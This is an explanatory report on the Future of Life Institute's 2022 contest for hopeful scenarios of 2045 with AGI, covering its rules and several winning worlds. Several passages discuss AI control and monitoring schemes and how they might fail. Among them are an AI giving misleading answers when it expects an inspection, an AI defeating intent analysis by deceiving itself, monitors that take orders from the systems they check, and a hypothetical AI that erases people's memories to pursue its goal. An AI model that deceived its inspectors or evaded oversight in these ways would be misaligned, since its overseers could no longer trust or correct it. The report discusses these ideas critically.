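# The Future of Life Institute's 2022 contest for hopeful scenarios of 2045 with AGI

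## How the contest worked

In the first half of 2022, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, ran a competition for hopeful and detailed descriptions of the year 2045. Entrants had to imagine a world in which artificial general intelligence (AGI) had existed for at least five years and in which people would still want to live. FLI used "AGI" to mean AI that is at least as good as a human at every task. It offered up to $100,000 in prizes, received finished entries from 144 teams and later made a podcast series about the eight winning worlds.

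The contest used worldbuilding, which means constructing a fictional world in consistent detail, including its history, politics and technology. Novelists and screenwriters do this to create settings for their stories. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive vice-president, used Star Wars as his example in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI’s Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), recorded with Yelizarova, who managed the contest. In Star Wars, travel faster than light is easy and AI is apparently hard, since the robots are only about as clever as people. Everything in that world has to fit rules like these, and a viewer would be surprised to see something from Star Trek. FLI wanted entrants to develop a future for the real world with the same consistency, starting from 2022. These entries were called "worldbuilds".

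### Why FLI wanted hopeful futures

Many people know the Future of Life Institute (FLI) for its warnings about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster. FLI launched the contest with a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where it described that work as only half of its mission. The other half is to promote ways of using the same technologies to benefit life on Earth.

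The post listed four goals. First, FLI wanted people to think about the future more positively, because the mainstream media mostly offer them dystopias. Second, it wanted ideas for its policy work and for projects to run or fund. If entrants had to explain how their world avoided an arms race, some of their explanations might be worth investigating and then advocating. Several FLI policy initiatives had already come out of a worldbuilding event in 2019. Third, it hoped to find collaborators outside its usual circles, especially artists and writers, few of whom were in its network. Fourth, it wanted to improve its messaging.

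FLI based that last goal on the argument that a vivid picture of a disaster makes people react to the mere possibility and stop weighing the probability, so they may turn against a technology altogether. Telling them that much can be done to lower the risk is not enough, because they have no reason to accept any risk unless they know what they stand to gain. FLI found the gains hard to describe, since so few people had worked out what a good future with AGI could look like.

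Aguirre also made a more general case for the exercise. People's lives go differently when they set long-term goals, such as a career or a family, and he argued that a society can shape its future in the same way. He thought people had lately tended to assume that technology and capitalism would decide where they ended up, which he called "a very disempowered way to look at the world". He did not expect anyone to end up living in the world they had aimed for, but he thought a society with a goal would probably get closer to it than a society without one, and that people need some idea of a better world before they can start working toward it. He granted that imagining disasters is useful, for societies as for parents, but said that a parent who imagines only disasters will overlook a child's opportunities.

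Yelizarova thought hopeful worlds were harder to write than dystopias, because a detailed one needs answers to problems nobody has solved yet. "We're not trying to push utopia," she told the magazine IEEE Spectrum for *World Builders Put Happy Face On Superintelligent AI* (2022). The worlds could include conflict and struggle, as long as they gave people something to work toward.

### The ground rules

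A worldbuild had to be plausible, aspirational and consistent with a set of ground rules. Plausible did not mean likely. According to Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition*, the project page, entrants were free to pass over the most probable scenarios if their world was believable and held together. Aguirre added that it should obey the laws of physics and use technology that could exist by 2045. An aspirational world was one that people would like to inhabit. The ground rules were seven facts that every entrant had to accept:

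1. The year is 2045.
2. AGI has existed for at least five years.
3. Technology is moving fast, and AI is transforming one sector after another.
4. The US, the EU and China have kept a stable but uneasy balance of power.
5. India, Africa and South America are rising quickly as major players.
6. Challenges remain, but there have been no major wars or other global catastrophes.
7. The world is not a dystopia, and its prospects are good.

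Yelizarova said the scenarios were set in 2045 because it was near. Most people alive in 2022 could expect to live until then, and entrants could keep much of the world they knew, whereas they could reinvent almost everything in a scenario set in the very distant future.

FLI wanted attention on AI, so its rules on geopolitics kept the rest of the world as close to the present as possible. Three main centres of power had to remain, which ruled out both a world government and a world split into many small powers. One of the people responsible for the rules, replying to a comment under the launch post, described this as "varying one thing at a time" and said it was not a claim about what was most probable.

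AGI makes that stability hard to explain. Aguirre expected machines to be able to do most jobs, including intellectual ones, and productivity to soar. He acknowledged "a little bit of tension" between such a large change and a world that otherwise looks much like today's. He said part of the entrants' job was to resolve this tension by working out how people had kept control of AGI, what institutions this had required and why the world had not become radically different. On 21 January FLI added a note to the launch post explaining that it had stipulated peace and a stable balance of power so that entrants would concentrate on how to preserve them as AGI arrives. Some readers doubted that the seven rules could all hold at once.

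### What an entry contained

The ground rules settled where every world ended up, and entrants had to supply the route. They did so in four parts.

In the timeline, entrants listed at least two events and one data point for each year from 2022 to 2045. An event might be an invention or an international agreement, and a data point might be a change in GDP or life expectancy. FLI accepted timelines covering fewer than 23 years but put them at a disadvantage in judging, and it disqualified any covering fewer than ten. A 23-year timeline therefore had at least 46 events and 23 data points, which made it difficult to skip the awkward years just before and after AGI arrived.

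Entrants also wrote two short stories, each of 750 to 1,000 words, about a day in somebody's life in 2045. The stories could follow one person or two, anywhere in the world. Aguirre valued this format because concrete scenes raise questions that abstract forecasts leave out. A writer who puts a character in a self-driving car, rather than just predicting that such cars will be common, has to decide who owns it, what happens if the passenger has been drinking and whether the car spies on its passengers.

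The media piece could be art, video, music or anything else that was not text. It could be up to five minutes long and had to have been created since 1 January 2022. Several people commenting on the launch post disliked this requirement because they could write but had no talent for anything else. One planned to use an AI image generator, and another commenter replied that FLI seemed to be encouraging people to work together. All four parts of an entry had to fit together. For example, the story might show how an institution described in the written answers operated.

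Those answers made up the most demanding part of the entry. The launch post had fourteen questions, and the final form had thirteen, because FLI merged two about human rights. Entrants had to keep each answer under 250 words, although the launch post allowed 500 for the one on national government. Five of the questions dealt directly with power:

- Given the risks of very powerful AI, how has your world kept AGI safe and under control, "at least so far"?
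- Is one AI system much more capable than all the others, or are there a few such systems, or many of similar strength?
- How has your world avoided major AI arms races and wars?
- Who makes national decisions in the US, the EU and China, and what has advanced AI changed about that?
- Is wealth more or less equally distributed than in 2022, by how much, and how did that happen?

The rest covered a major problem that AI had solved, a new social institution, an important technology other than AI, changes in how countries govern new technologies, and one sector that AI had transformed. Entrants also had to give the life expectancy of the richest 1% and the poorest 20%, say which human rights were better or worse respected in the US and in a second country, and describe how people found fulfilment.

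Such questions called for specific answers rather than general optimism. David Wood, one of the entrants, posted his answers and timeline on his blog, dw2, in *Timeline to 2045* (2022). In his scenario, the world avoids arms races because governments agree, after a series of near-wars in the 2020s, to let independent narrow AI systems (systems capable in particular tasks but not in all of them) monitor every potential weapon of mass destruction. His new institution is an expanded G7, which becomes a group of 16 democracies in 2023 and grows to 40 members by 2030 and 90 by 2034. It uses economic sanctions to shut down anyone who evades its AI safety rules. Wood answered the question on national decisions separately for the US, the EU and China. American states adopt ranked-choice voting, and a candidate from neither of the old parties wins the 2032 presidential election. In the EU, an AI "house"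 reviews draft laws and proposes amendments, which human politicians may refuse. China moves to fuller democracy from the mid-2030s. His timeline includes the same developments, and in it the share of humanity living in full democracies rises from 6.4% in 2023 to 100% in 2041.

A reader can question whether sanctions by 90 democracies would stop a determined state, or why the Chinese leadership would change course in that decade. But in 250 words, a writer can name an institution but rarely show how it would work. Wood's monitoring scheme, for example, depends on public trust in a worldwide surveillance system. In his scenario, people trust the system because its software demonstrates that it is trustworthy, and he refers briefly to cryptographic ideas from blockchain technology.

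In the question about wealth, FLI asked entrants to use the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. Entrants could still avoid giving the numbers this called for. Wood described inequality rising in the 2020s and falling in the 2030s, and gave causes for both, but no figures. The Harmonic AGI Team, another entrant, wrote that 70% of countries would have a coefficient below 0.4 in 2045, but gave no figure for 2022, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

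### Judging, prizes and turnout

Entries closed on 15 April 2022. The judges had a month to choose 20 finalists, whose worlds FLI then published online. Anyone could vote and comment on them for another month, and the judges were to use this feedback when they ranked the finalists for prizes.

Finalists could canvass for support. In *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest*, Jackson Wagner encouraged forum readers to send feedback, recommended three rival entries and declared his own the best. FLI had planned to name the winners on 15 June but did so on 30 June. The Millennium Project (2022), a futures-research organisation whose team shared fourth place, reported the announcement that day, thanked its supporters and noted that its video had drawn more than 1,000 visits and 100 likes.

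FLI offered $20,000 to the overall winner, $10,000 to each of two second-place entries, $2,000 to each of five third-place entries and $1,000 to each of ten fourth-place entries. These 18 ranked prizes added up to $60,000. The judges could also award up to five extra prizes of up to $2,000 each for anything they particularly liked, such as a film from an entry that had otherwise won nothing, for a maximum total of $70,000. There were 20 finalists, so almost everyone who passed the first cut could expect some money.

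FLI paid larger teams more because Aguirre thought that splitting a fixed sum evenly would discourage people from working together. A team of five received double the listed prize, so a first-place team of that size would get $40,000 instead of the $20,000 for a solo winner, or $8,000 per member instead of $4,000. The scaling also explains why descriptions of the total prize money differ. FLI advertised up to $100,000 in some places and more than $100,000 in others, while IEEE Spectrum gave a maximum of $140,000, which is what FLI would owe if five-person teams won every prize.

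The 144 teams had 352 members from 44 countries, an average of between two and three per team. According to The Millennium Project, about 500 teams had registered, so roughly seven in ten never finished. In its *FLI January 2022 Newsletter* (2022), FLI invited writers, economists, AI researchers, students, film-makers and science-fiction enthusiasts. The institute had hoped to meet people from outside its own network, but the totals don't show how many of the 352 were new to FLI.

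The Future of Life Institute announced two second prizes and five third prizes, but its podcast series about the winners, *Imagine A World*, lists three worlds in second place and four in third. Both versions add up to eight winners, counting first place, so the judges may have moved one team up from third to second.

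## The first- and second-prize worlds

The podcast series lists "To Light" in first place, with "Peace Through Prophecy", "Core Central" and "Crossing Points" sharing second. Each explains differently how people might survive the arrival of AGI. "To Light", by Mako Yass, imagines researchers finding something frightening inside an AI. "Peace Through Prophecy", by Jackson Wagner's team, imagines governments that make better decisions. "Core Central", by a team from Cambridge, gives every country the same AI system. "Crossing Points", by a team based mostly in Bristol, keeps AGI rare and concentrates on the simpler tools that most people would use.

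### "To Light"

Yass, who lives in Auckland and has a background in programming and analytic philosophy, wrote his entry alone. He told the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Imagine A World* that he entered because other people kept saying the contest's requirements were impossible to meet. He thought their argument was good but had gaps.

Yass assumed that a machine-learning system would at some point abruptly start to set its own strategies and act on them. It might then be too powerful to switch off, so people would get no second chance to correct its goals. Companies and governments would have to slow down before that happened. Yass doubted that abstract arguments about a future danger would persuade them, so he planned to show them a present one. He called this plan "Demonstration of Cataclysmic Trajectory", or "demoncatting" for short, and explained it at length in an appendix on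 the Effective Altruism Forum.

Before AGI exists, researchers start building tools for reading the internal format in which an AI stores its knowledge. They look for facts that any well-informed mind would contain. Suppose they find that A is B, C is B, and A is D C, where each letter stands for an unknown symbol. Many meanings would fit, but fewer fit with each further link they find, until only one is left: the sky is blue, the ocean is blue, and the sky is above the ocean. Matching one huge web of facts against another is a hard computational problem, and Yass wasn't sure how good the existing methods were. He also assumed that the format would be fairly legible, but admitted that this might be wrong, since nobody is close to decoding the format that the human brain uses.

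Next, the researchers find the process the AI uses to ask itself questions, and insert their own about what it expects to happen if they release it. One of Yass's examples is whether anything like humans would still be walking around in an Earth-like environment 100 years after the AI got unrestricted, unmonitored access to the internet. He preferred questions in physical terms, such as how many human-shaped skeletons will be in the solar system, because he thought the parts of an AI that deal with ordinary language were the most likely to lie.

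If the answers are alarming, the researchers take them to world leaders. In Yass's world, the leaders agree to a moratorium on unjustifiably risky research and set up the Allied World for Strong Artificial Intelligence, which every advanced AI research institution has to join. All the major powers take part. The alliance's researchers work together in secure virtual spaces and eventually build an aligned AGI. Virtual reality makes such cooperation easier because users can meet someone from a rival organisation as easily as a colleague. By 2037 the average user spends almost 90% of their waking hours in it, through headsets the size of ordinary glasses.

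Yass wrote that his method "is not a reliable test for alignment". An AI that expected an inspection might produce misleading answers, and he did not know how to prevent this. The method could also raise a false alarm. If people in the distant future chose to change their bodies, for instance, a count of skeletons would make a future they wanted look like a massacre. Yass argued that the method is still useful because it only has to produce clear evidence of danger some of the time, not certify that an AI is safe.

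This defence covers the alarming answers better than the reassuring ones. A government that wanted to go ahead could present a reassuring answer as proof of safety, whatever the researchers said about its limits. An alarming answer might also fail to bring countries together, since a government that learns how dangerous AGI is may decide it cannot let a rival control it first. Yass knew this step was uncertain. Before the contest he saw no solution to the geopolitical problem, and afterwards he thought he had found one that might work.

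By 2045, the alliance's AGI has spread across the world and become what Yass calls Peace. It learns what each person wants and reconciles those wishes, so control by the AI and control by humans are much the same. For wishes that conflict, he looked to cooperative bargaining theory, the mathematical study of how parties with different aims can reach agreement. In his timeline, an international convention settles on a method after a week of relaxed discussion. He later listed that quick settlement among his jokes and conceded that he had been overconfident about simple ways of combining everyone's wishes, a problem he left open although his world's government depends on it. For example, if a tiny faction could one day exterminate everybody else, the majority might need a way to disempower it.

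The project's first drug is Brightmoss, a pill that eradicates most diseases and greatly extends life. It is partly alive and stays in the body, and dove-shaped drones deliver it for free. People can also choose "tempering", a form of mind uploading that transfers a mind to a tougher medium, makes it more intelligent and lets it live indefinitely. Yass had no concrete idea of how this would work and thought nobody in the 2020s could have one. Some people move into space and build enormous structures around the sun.

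Wealth is almost equal, because every human receives the same share of humanity's future resources. Everyone also gets the best possible financial advice. Yass hoped that this would keep the distribution fair without further transfers, but he wasn't certain.

Some people refuse the treatments. They live in low-technology retreats, where they call Brightmoss "Apophys", after a flesh-eating fungus, and warn each other about side effects that it does not have. Many die because they believe these warnings. Nobody forces them to take the pill, though others keep trying to persuade them, and anyone who changes their mind is welcome. Yass thought a good future had to allow people to refuse, but he also regarded each of these deaths as a tragedy. He featured the refusers prominently in his stories because they are where his world still has problems, and said he should have made it clearer that very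 few people live this way.

### "Peace Through Prophecy"

Yass's plan depends on leaders responding well to a warning, which Wagner did not think today's governments would do. In *Improved Governance on the Critical Path to AI Alignment by 2045* (Wagner, 2022), he pointed to Covid-19, a threat experts had described in detail for decades and most countries still handled badly. A warning about AI would be harder to understand and might leave less time. So in the world he created with Diana Gurvich and Holly Oatley, who wrote its short stories, governments improve first and deal with alignment afterwards.

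The main tool is the prediction market, in which people bet on future events. If a contract pays $1 when an event happens and sells for 70 cents, traders as a group put the probability at about 70%. Anyone with better information can make money by correcting the price, which reveals what they know.

Wagner's United States uses these markets to make laws, a system called futarchy. People still elect Congress, but it debates the make-up of a weighted index that includes life expectancy, social trust and GDP, instead of passing laws or budgets directly. Traders then bet on whether a proposed law would raise or lower the index. If the forecast is positive, the law passes automatically, as long as it is easy to understand, respects people's rights and meets a few other basic conditions.

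Wagner also named liquid democracy among the mechanisms that help governments decide more wisely, though it is not part of his answer about who governs the US, the EU and China. Under liquid democracy, each person may vote directly or hand the vote to a delegate. Someone who has no time to study energy policy can give their vote to a person who understands it, and can take it back without waiting for an election if the delegate does badly.

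The reforms begin almost by accident in 2024, when China encourages its local governments to automate administration with AI. Most provinces make modest changes, but some let economic models set certain taxes, use AI research assistants to weigh the costs and benefits of policies, or combine AI with prediction markets. These experiments go better than expected. Neighbouring regions and rival powers copy them to get the same economic growth, and each reform makes the next one easier. For example, a new prediction market might recommend that the US replace its electoral college with a national popular vote.

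By 2045 China's provinces have much more freedom, and its highest governing body is the Central Committee, now made up mostly of provincial governors. The EU moves more cautiously and develops open-source institutions that countries such as Brazil and Indonesia adopt.

The most dangerous moment in the story comes despite better government. Armed forces rush to adopt AI in the 2030s, and in 2038 American and Chinese systems on either side of the South China Sea start responding to each other's moves by recommending more aggressive postures. For about a day, each country believes the other is invading, until high-level talks end what becomes known as the Flash Crash War. Prediction markets and AI-assisted analysts then quickly identify alignment as the problem to solve.

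In the Delhi Accords of 2040, the powers nationalise their top laboratories and merge them into one Alignment Project. They take control of chip factories and supercomputers, ban dangerous research, and cap inequality and the pace of economic growth. Companies and individuals can still use AI of nearly human ability through a controlled online service. Wagner explained this cooperation partly by arguing that countries have less reason to compete for superintelligence if nobody can say what "winning" would mean after it arrives. By 2045 the Project has released a few slightly superhuman AGIs, with strict limits, for medicine and safety research, but it is still working to make superintelligence safe.

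The Flash Crash War exposes a weakness in the argument. By 2038, after more than a decade of reform, the improved governments still constantly deploy new systems without paying enough attention to alignment, and it takes a near-war to change their minds. Wagner could answer that good institutions turn a scare into a sensible response, and that Covid-19 showed what happens without them. But the scenario still depends on a scare large enough to frighten everyone and small enough to do little damage. The timing is also tight, because the Accords come in the last year in which the contest's rules allowed AGI to appear.

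Real prediction markets have grown a lot since 2022. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) podcast *Are Prediction Markets Forecasting Tools or Virtual Casinos?* puts their size in the billions of dollars, and its title sums up the dispute about them. *Prediction Markets as "Truth Machines"* (2026) describes a problem that matters more for Wagner's system. A policymaker who bets on an interest-rate decision might change the decision to win the bet, and the market would then distort the policy it was meant to forecast. Goodell Ugalde's *How Markets Price Reality* also treats these markets as a challenge for public institutions, because they attach financial incentives to public processes as well as to outcomes.

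The incentive would be much stronger in a country where a positive forecast turns a bill into law. A company that stood to gain billions from a bill could afford to lose millions pushing up the bill's forecast. Other traders would profit by betting against the company, but only if they had enough money and could tell that the price was wrong. A law could also get a positive forecast despite damaging something Congress left out of the index. One reader of Wagner's post pointed him to a 2021 essay in which Vaintrob advised the effective altruism community not to spend resources on promoting futarchy.

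Wagner did not expect humanity to be as lucky in reality as it is in his story. He thought that ideas like futarchy would need deliberate support, and that work on governance might come too late if AGI arrived by 2030.

### "Core Central"

Seven academics wrote "Core Central": Lara Mani, John Burden, Henry Shevlin, Beba Cibralic, Jessica Bland, Clarissa Rios Rojas and Catherine Richards. They came from two neighbouring research centres at Cambridge, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Mani, who studies how to communicate about catastrophic risks, brought the team together. She told the Future of Life Institute that some of them had hardly ever tried to think optimistically about the future.

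In their timeline, several scares over runaway AI push researchers to work on control, and funding for alignment rises steeply from the late 2020s. AGI arrives in 2040. Its designers borrow the general pattern of connections in the human mind instead of building a bigger chatbot. This allows them to do "intent analysis", which means finding out both an AI's goal and how it plans to reach it. Burden gave the example of an AI that removes unlicensed music from the internet and then starts erasing it from people's memories. Its goal of protecting copyright sounds harmless, but anyone who saw the plan would stop it. He could not say in detail how intent analysis would work, and he acknowledged that an AI might defeat it by deceiving itself.

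The AGI is a single system with many parts, called Cores. In CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), Core Central runs on the largest supercomputer ever built, underground in an unclaimed part of Antarctica. It directs Continental and Regional Cores, which help administer their areas, and others that specialise in fields such as health or education. Signals take time to cross the planet, so each Core has to make many decisions for itself. Burden compared the arrangement to an octopus, whose arms contain much of its nervous system.

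Most people seldom notice the Cores, which are too alien to talk to. They deal instead with Avatars, friendly and often humanlike machines that work as teachers, doctors, therapists and diplomats. The Avatars stay in constant contact with the Cores.

The Preservation and Alignment Organisation, a specialised agency of the UN, oversees the system. It has about 10,000 human staff as well as parts of the AI. Its Alignment Corroboration Officers, who include both humans and Avatars, make sure that Core Central considers values and cultures from all over the world. The organisation also monitors individual Cores, and if one starts to pursue the wrong goals, Core Central would probably remove it. Burden stressed that the organisation can only preserve alignment, so somebody has to get the AI's goals right beforehand.

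The inspectors are less independent than they look. An AI system created the organisation, and the Avatars among its officers receive instructions from the Cores they are supposed to check. If Core Central went wrong, the human officers would have to notice without much help, and no rival system could restrain it. The team accepted that risk because Burden feared that two powerful AGIs with slightly different values might fight over how best to help humanity. He also recognised that so much centralisation could end in totalitarianism.

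It is unclear who governs this world. Countries adopt the Cores because their neighbours are visibly better off with them, and by 2043 every government has done so. The EU has become more of a federation, and South America and Africa have formed similar unions. When the timeline ends, countries are about to vote on whether to merge into a single world state.

The contest's rules required a stable but uneasy balance between the US, the EU and China. The team technically met this requirement, since all three still exist in 2045 and the vote has not taken place. It is less clear whether there is still a balance of power. All three rely on the same system for advice, and Burden expected it to nudge societies towards unity, sometimes through measures that would be unpopular at first. He thought a formal merger would be close to symbolic because most of the work would already have been done. The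 judges still gave the entry second prize, although FLI meant the rule to keep geopolitics familiar and a world in which rival powers share one adviser is not very familiar.

In an earlier CSER announcement, the team wrote that their world "isn't perfect" and still has many problems. Some groups oppose integration and want weaker AI systems of their own, and Burden expected such movements to persist.

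### "Crossing Points"

"Crossing Points" may account for the difference between the two prize lists. The written description of its episode lists it in second place, but the host introduces it as a third-place winner. Elaine Czech, Vanessa Hanschke and Tashi Namgyal, all doctoral researchers at the University of Bristol, wrote it with Susan Lechelt of the University of Edinburgh and Nicol Ogston, a British civil servant.

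AGI matters less here than in the other three worlds. It needs so much computing power that few can afford it, and a UN consortium regulates it heavily, so its users are mainly governments and large companies. The US and the EU, for example, use AGIs to predict the results of policies. Hanschke told the Future of Life Institute that AI sits in data centres and consumes a great deal of energy, though people often imagine it as something in the cloud that could be everywhere. National governments remain in charge, and human nature stays much the same.

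The team was more interested in who takes part in designing AI. Developers usually build a product for people like themselves and add features for everyone else later, if at all. In inclusive design, developers involve older people, disabled people and speakers of minority languages from the start. They ask them what they need, pay them properly for their time and change the product in response. They also consider whether AI is the right answer. Czech, who studies technology for older adults, said the people she works with often need better transport or a policy change more than a new device.

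Hanschke did not think designers could ever finish this work, and it remains unfinished in 2045. In one of the stories, an Indonesian grandfather complains that his advanced healthcare AI doesn't understand his dialect. SkillJump, a popular AI tutor that suggests what its users might learn next, began as a corporate training system, and an activist collective took it over when the company failed. AI at first devalues creative work, but handmade goods come back into fashion, and tracking tools help artists get credit when others use their work.

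In this world, an extremist group of "heavily unplugged men" lives off the grid and sometimes carries out terrorist attacks. Other people condemn the attacks but take seriously the group's complaint that nobody can buy goods or use a passport without giving up personal data. This leads to a wide debate about consent and data ownership. Having no data is also a problem, because countries discriminate against migrants they know nothing about.

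These changes could make AI fairer and more useful, but they would not make AGI safe. High costs and strict rules limit how many people can run an AGI, but they don't ensure that the AGIs people do run pursue the right goals. The limit would also weaken if computing became much cheaper.

Ogston's scheme for preventing war has a similar gap. An AGI decides where to put stockpiles and trade routes to reduce tension between countries, but the countries begin to fight over control of the AGI. It responds by creating a virtual war zone, where they compete for shares that give them a say in its updates. Czech compared this to betting on sport, and to the Olympics as an outlet for national rivalry. The scheme would work only if a country that lost the virtual war accepted the result, even though it still had a real army.

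In the team's world, robots take over so much manual work that governments expand universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Czech said the team had read encouraging articles about such payments, but that none of its members was an economist and an economist would need to check whether their world was feasible.

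## The third-prize worlds and what the eight share

The four third-prize teams had very different ideas about how to live safely with AGI. In "Digital Nations", people bring it up like a child, and in "Hall of Mirrors", they lock it away. In "AI for the People", it shares human bodies, and in "Computing Counsel", AI systems watch one another.

### "Digital Nations"

Conrad Whitaker, who advises start-ups in Nairobi, started this world with Dexter Findley, a writer and film-maker who works in humanitarian aid. They felt something was missing, so they brought in Tracey Kamande, a chemist by training who co-founded a company that makes science kits for children. All three lived in Kenya at the time. They wanted a less Western view of the future and looked for trends that readers elsewhere might overlook.

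In their timeline, rising seas drive most Tongans from their islands, and the UN recognises Tonga as a digital state that can issue passports and a currency without holding any land. Other online communities then seek the same status. Whitaker told the Future of Life Institute that this would be a natural next step for people who already organise through clubs and Facebook groups. He guessed that there might be about as many digital nations in 2045 as physical ones, though fewer with real power. People could belong to several and leave when they liked.

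Whitaker described a state partly by its monopoly on violence, and a community without land has no obvious way to enforce such a monopoly. A digital nation could fine or expel a member who broke its laws, but it would need a physical state to arrest them.

The team assumed that systems like ChatGPT would prove fundamentally limited. Whitaker thought existing systems could only recombine their training data, and he proposed testing an AI by giving it everything people had written by 1905 and seeing whether it comes up with general relativity. In the team's world, researchers get past this limit with computers modelled on the brain, which depart from the standard design of separate processor and memory. Whitaker said he wouldn't bet on that particular breakthrough, but the story needed a breakthrough of some kind.

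The results are "digital persons", conscious beings who grow up in digital nurseries. Strict control makes them stunted or even suicidal, so people let them argue, make mistakes and learn. Whitaker reasoned that children rebel when adults suppress them, and that any mind corrects its errors best through open discussion. Some digital persons later establish their own nations. In the team's video, Kamande plays a digital person who tries to persuade humans to join her nation.

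Digital persons also dislike upgrading themselves quickly, because it threatens their sense of self, and thinking too fast makes them anxious. Whitaker acknowledged that the team had needed something to prevent a runaway increase in intelligence. The aversion prevents this only if every digital person shares it and no developer finds a way to remove it.

Progress on poverty is slow. Freer trade and open borders make many African countries richer, and Congo ends extreme poverty around 2038, but population growth offsets much of the gain. Inequality hardly improves until digital persons suggest new remedies. When asked what such moral progress might look like, Whitaker could only express the hope that digital persons would find a third option in dilemmas where both known answers are bad.

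### "Hall of Mirrors"

Michael Vassar, a former president of the AI safety organization Machine Intelligence Research Institute, devised most of this world. Matija Franklin, a doctoral student in AI ethics and alignment, helped him judge what readers would accept, and Bryce Hidysmith wrote the stories and music.

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, keeps the only AGI, Siren, in quarantine. Siren has composed music and written books on a few carefully chosen subjects. Even people who only hear the music go through screening and follow-up checks. Vassar told the Future of Life Institute that giving Siren more than the tiniest influence would end the world almost immediately.

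Everyone else uses narrow AI. In Vassar's scenario, it nearly matches well-regarded human experts at most of the tasks that society measures and standardises, but it can't do original mathematics or contribute to physics. Most people don't know how it differs from AGI, which is partly why hardly anyone outside DeepMind funds AGI research.

Narrow AI also divides people into media bubbles. The first products to reach children online draw them into one version of reality. The biggest bubble is Chinese and promotes Confucian virtues, with machines that help people express gratitude to their parents. Hundreds of millions of others live in pornographic worlds under what Vassar called effective mind control. In the US, Microsoft, Amazon, Tesla and Walmart are almost the only organisations that can still do anything on a large scale. Cryptocurrency hides wealth so well that kidnapping gangs keep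 the best records of who is rich, and start-ups buy these records to find investors.

People lose a shared reality but gain comfort in exchange. Energy is almost free, travel is cheap, and children learn four or five times as fast as today. Narrow AI could replace all office workers, but most keep their jobs, which consist largely of office politics. AI therapists help them recover. Vassar stressed that people lead calm lives.

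He considered this close to the best case, and thought it more than 70% likely that such a system would collapse before it got that far. He called it "extremely contrived" for AGI to arrive as fast as it does in his story and for people to handle it well enough to have "more than a fraction of a percent chance of survival". He expected humanity to survive in reality only because he expected AGI to come much more slowly. He believed that using AGI safely would take thousands of years' worth of philosophical progress, a figure he gave no calculation for, and that nobody could fit this into 20 years.

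### "AI for the People"

Chi Rainer Bornfree, a writer with a doctorate in rhetoric, led this entry. The other members were Bornfree's spouse, Micah White, who co-created the Occupy Wall Street protest movement, and the illustrator J.R. Harris. Bornfree worried that companies, which have to make money, would decide what AI was for, and wondered what activists and artists would do with it.

In the US and the UK, committees of people chosen by lot take over lawmaking, a method called sortition. Bornfree pointed out to the Future of Life Institute that juries already work this way, and that ancient Athenians would have called elected government an oligarchy. A lottery also brings in people who would never seek office. Plato objected that nobody would let just anyone build a warship. Bornfree replied that politics has no single best answer, though shipbuilding may have one, and that people learn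 politics by taking part. Committee members would hear from experts before deciding, as senators do now. They would still depend on whoever chose the experts, and AI might help choose them.

AI also lets people communicate with animals, first chimpanzees and then other mammals, after researchers test brain implants on other species. A person with an implant could hear a dog bark, blink to select translation and hear the meaning in English. Bornfree expected the vocabulary to be small and didn't know whether humans could answer. Communicating with animals makes people feel less like the centre of the universe, and a campaign wins legal personhood for animals. Bornfree imagined animals giving evidence to lawmakers, but with only humans sitting on the committees.

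The implants are also the team's answer to the alignment problem, because an AI that lives partly in a human body has a reason to keep the planet habitable. Its main servers orbit the Earth, on the model of the International Space Station, so that no country owns them. The host asked why an AI would not identify with its servers instead, and Bornfree answered that the AI would enjoy the sensory experience a body provides. But an AI could value human senses without caring what humans want.

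People earn a basic income by selling their data through Our Time, a social network that anonymous hackers designed to encourage empathy. Bornfree did not know how the network itself would make a profit. A currency backed by stored carbon rewards people for keeping carbon out of the air. The team based it on Klima, a real cryptocurrency that Bornfree and White had invested in.

People lose privacy and some independence under these arrangements. One implant feature, Other POV, lets users sense what someone else feels. Bornfree saw the privacy problems and wanted people to control access, as they do when they share their location with friends. But refusing access would be harder for someone who needed the income from their data.

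### "Computing Counsel"

Mark L., a machine-learning specialist, and Natalia C., a biological anthropologist, wrote this world, and Patrick B., a mechanical engineer, made the art. All three belong to the same weekly art club, and their world is full of small groups like it. In their 2045, people share what they make with 20 to 100 friends instead of competing for attention from thousands of strangers.

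Each person has a group of AI advisers that help with their projects, while the human stays in charge. Each adviser contains a "parliament" of simpler systems that compete to decide what it does next. The advisers run on chips that cannot alter or easily copy themselves, which makes it harder for one to take over. They also watch each other and punish any that misbehave. Mark L. admitted to the Future of Life Institute that he had no good answer to how the parts would stay in balance.

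Developers in this world first give early AI systems a "death drive", an urge to destroy themselves that operates unless something keeps suppressing it, so that a system that escapes control will shut down. One system mistakes similar systems for part of itself and destroys them too. Mark L. warned people not to try giving AI systems a death drive. By 2045 society accepts AI systems as persons and regards the death drive as a moral disaster.

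Before they have advisers, people have filters that share what their owners bought and whether they liked it. Advertising becomes useless because the filters rely on other buyers more than on the seller. Companies run out of ways to take money from one another and begin lobbying for a basic income. A company that makes up 20% of the economy and pays a fifth of the cost would expect to gain if it thought it could capture 40% of what people spend from the payments. But the filters also direct customers to small new firms with better products, so the money spreads further than the lobbyists intended. A single dominant company would have no rivals to take money from, so the scheme would never start.

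Better advice also has a drawback. If someone eats garlic at lunch, every adviser in town might separately suggest avoiding them that afternoon, and the person would never know why. Mark L. acknowledged that this could become a subtle form of discrimination, and that people might change themselves to fit in. AI-made entertainment suits each viewer so well that some cannot stop watching. A movement of "neo-ascetics" resists it, and some members also use a brain treatment to remove their sexual desire.

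### The eight worlds side by side

| World | How people keep AGI safe | One system or many | Who makes decisions | How people share wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To Light | A global alliance pauses risky research, then builds an aligned AGI | One | The AGI, by reconciling everyone's wishes | Equal shares of humanity's future resources |
| Peace Through Prophecy | One international project, with strict limits on what it releases | A few, all from that project | In the US, Congress sets goals and prediction markets select laws | An international agreement caps inequality |
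| Core Central | Designers check the AI's goals and plans, and a UN agency monitors it | One, with many parts | Governments, with growing influence from the AI | The AI supports local efforts to increase equality |
| Crossing Points | High costs and a UN consortium restrict its use | Several | National governments | Basic income |
| Digital Nations | A free upbringing, and a dislike of rapid upgrades | Many | Physical and digital nations | Unequally, until digital persons suggest remedies |
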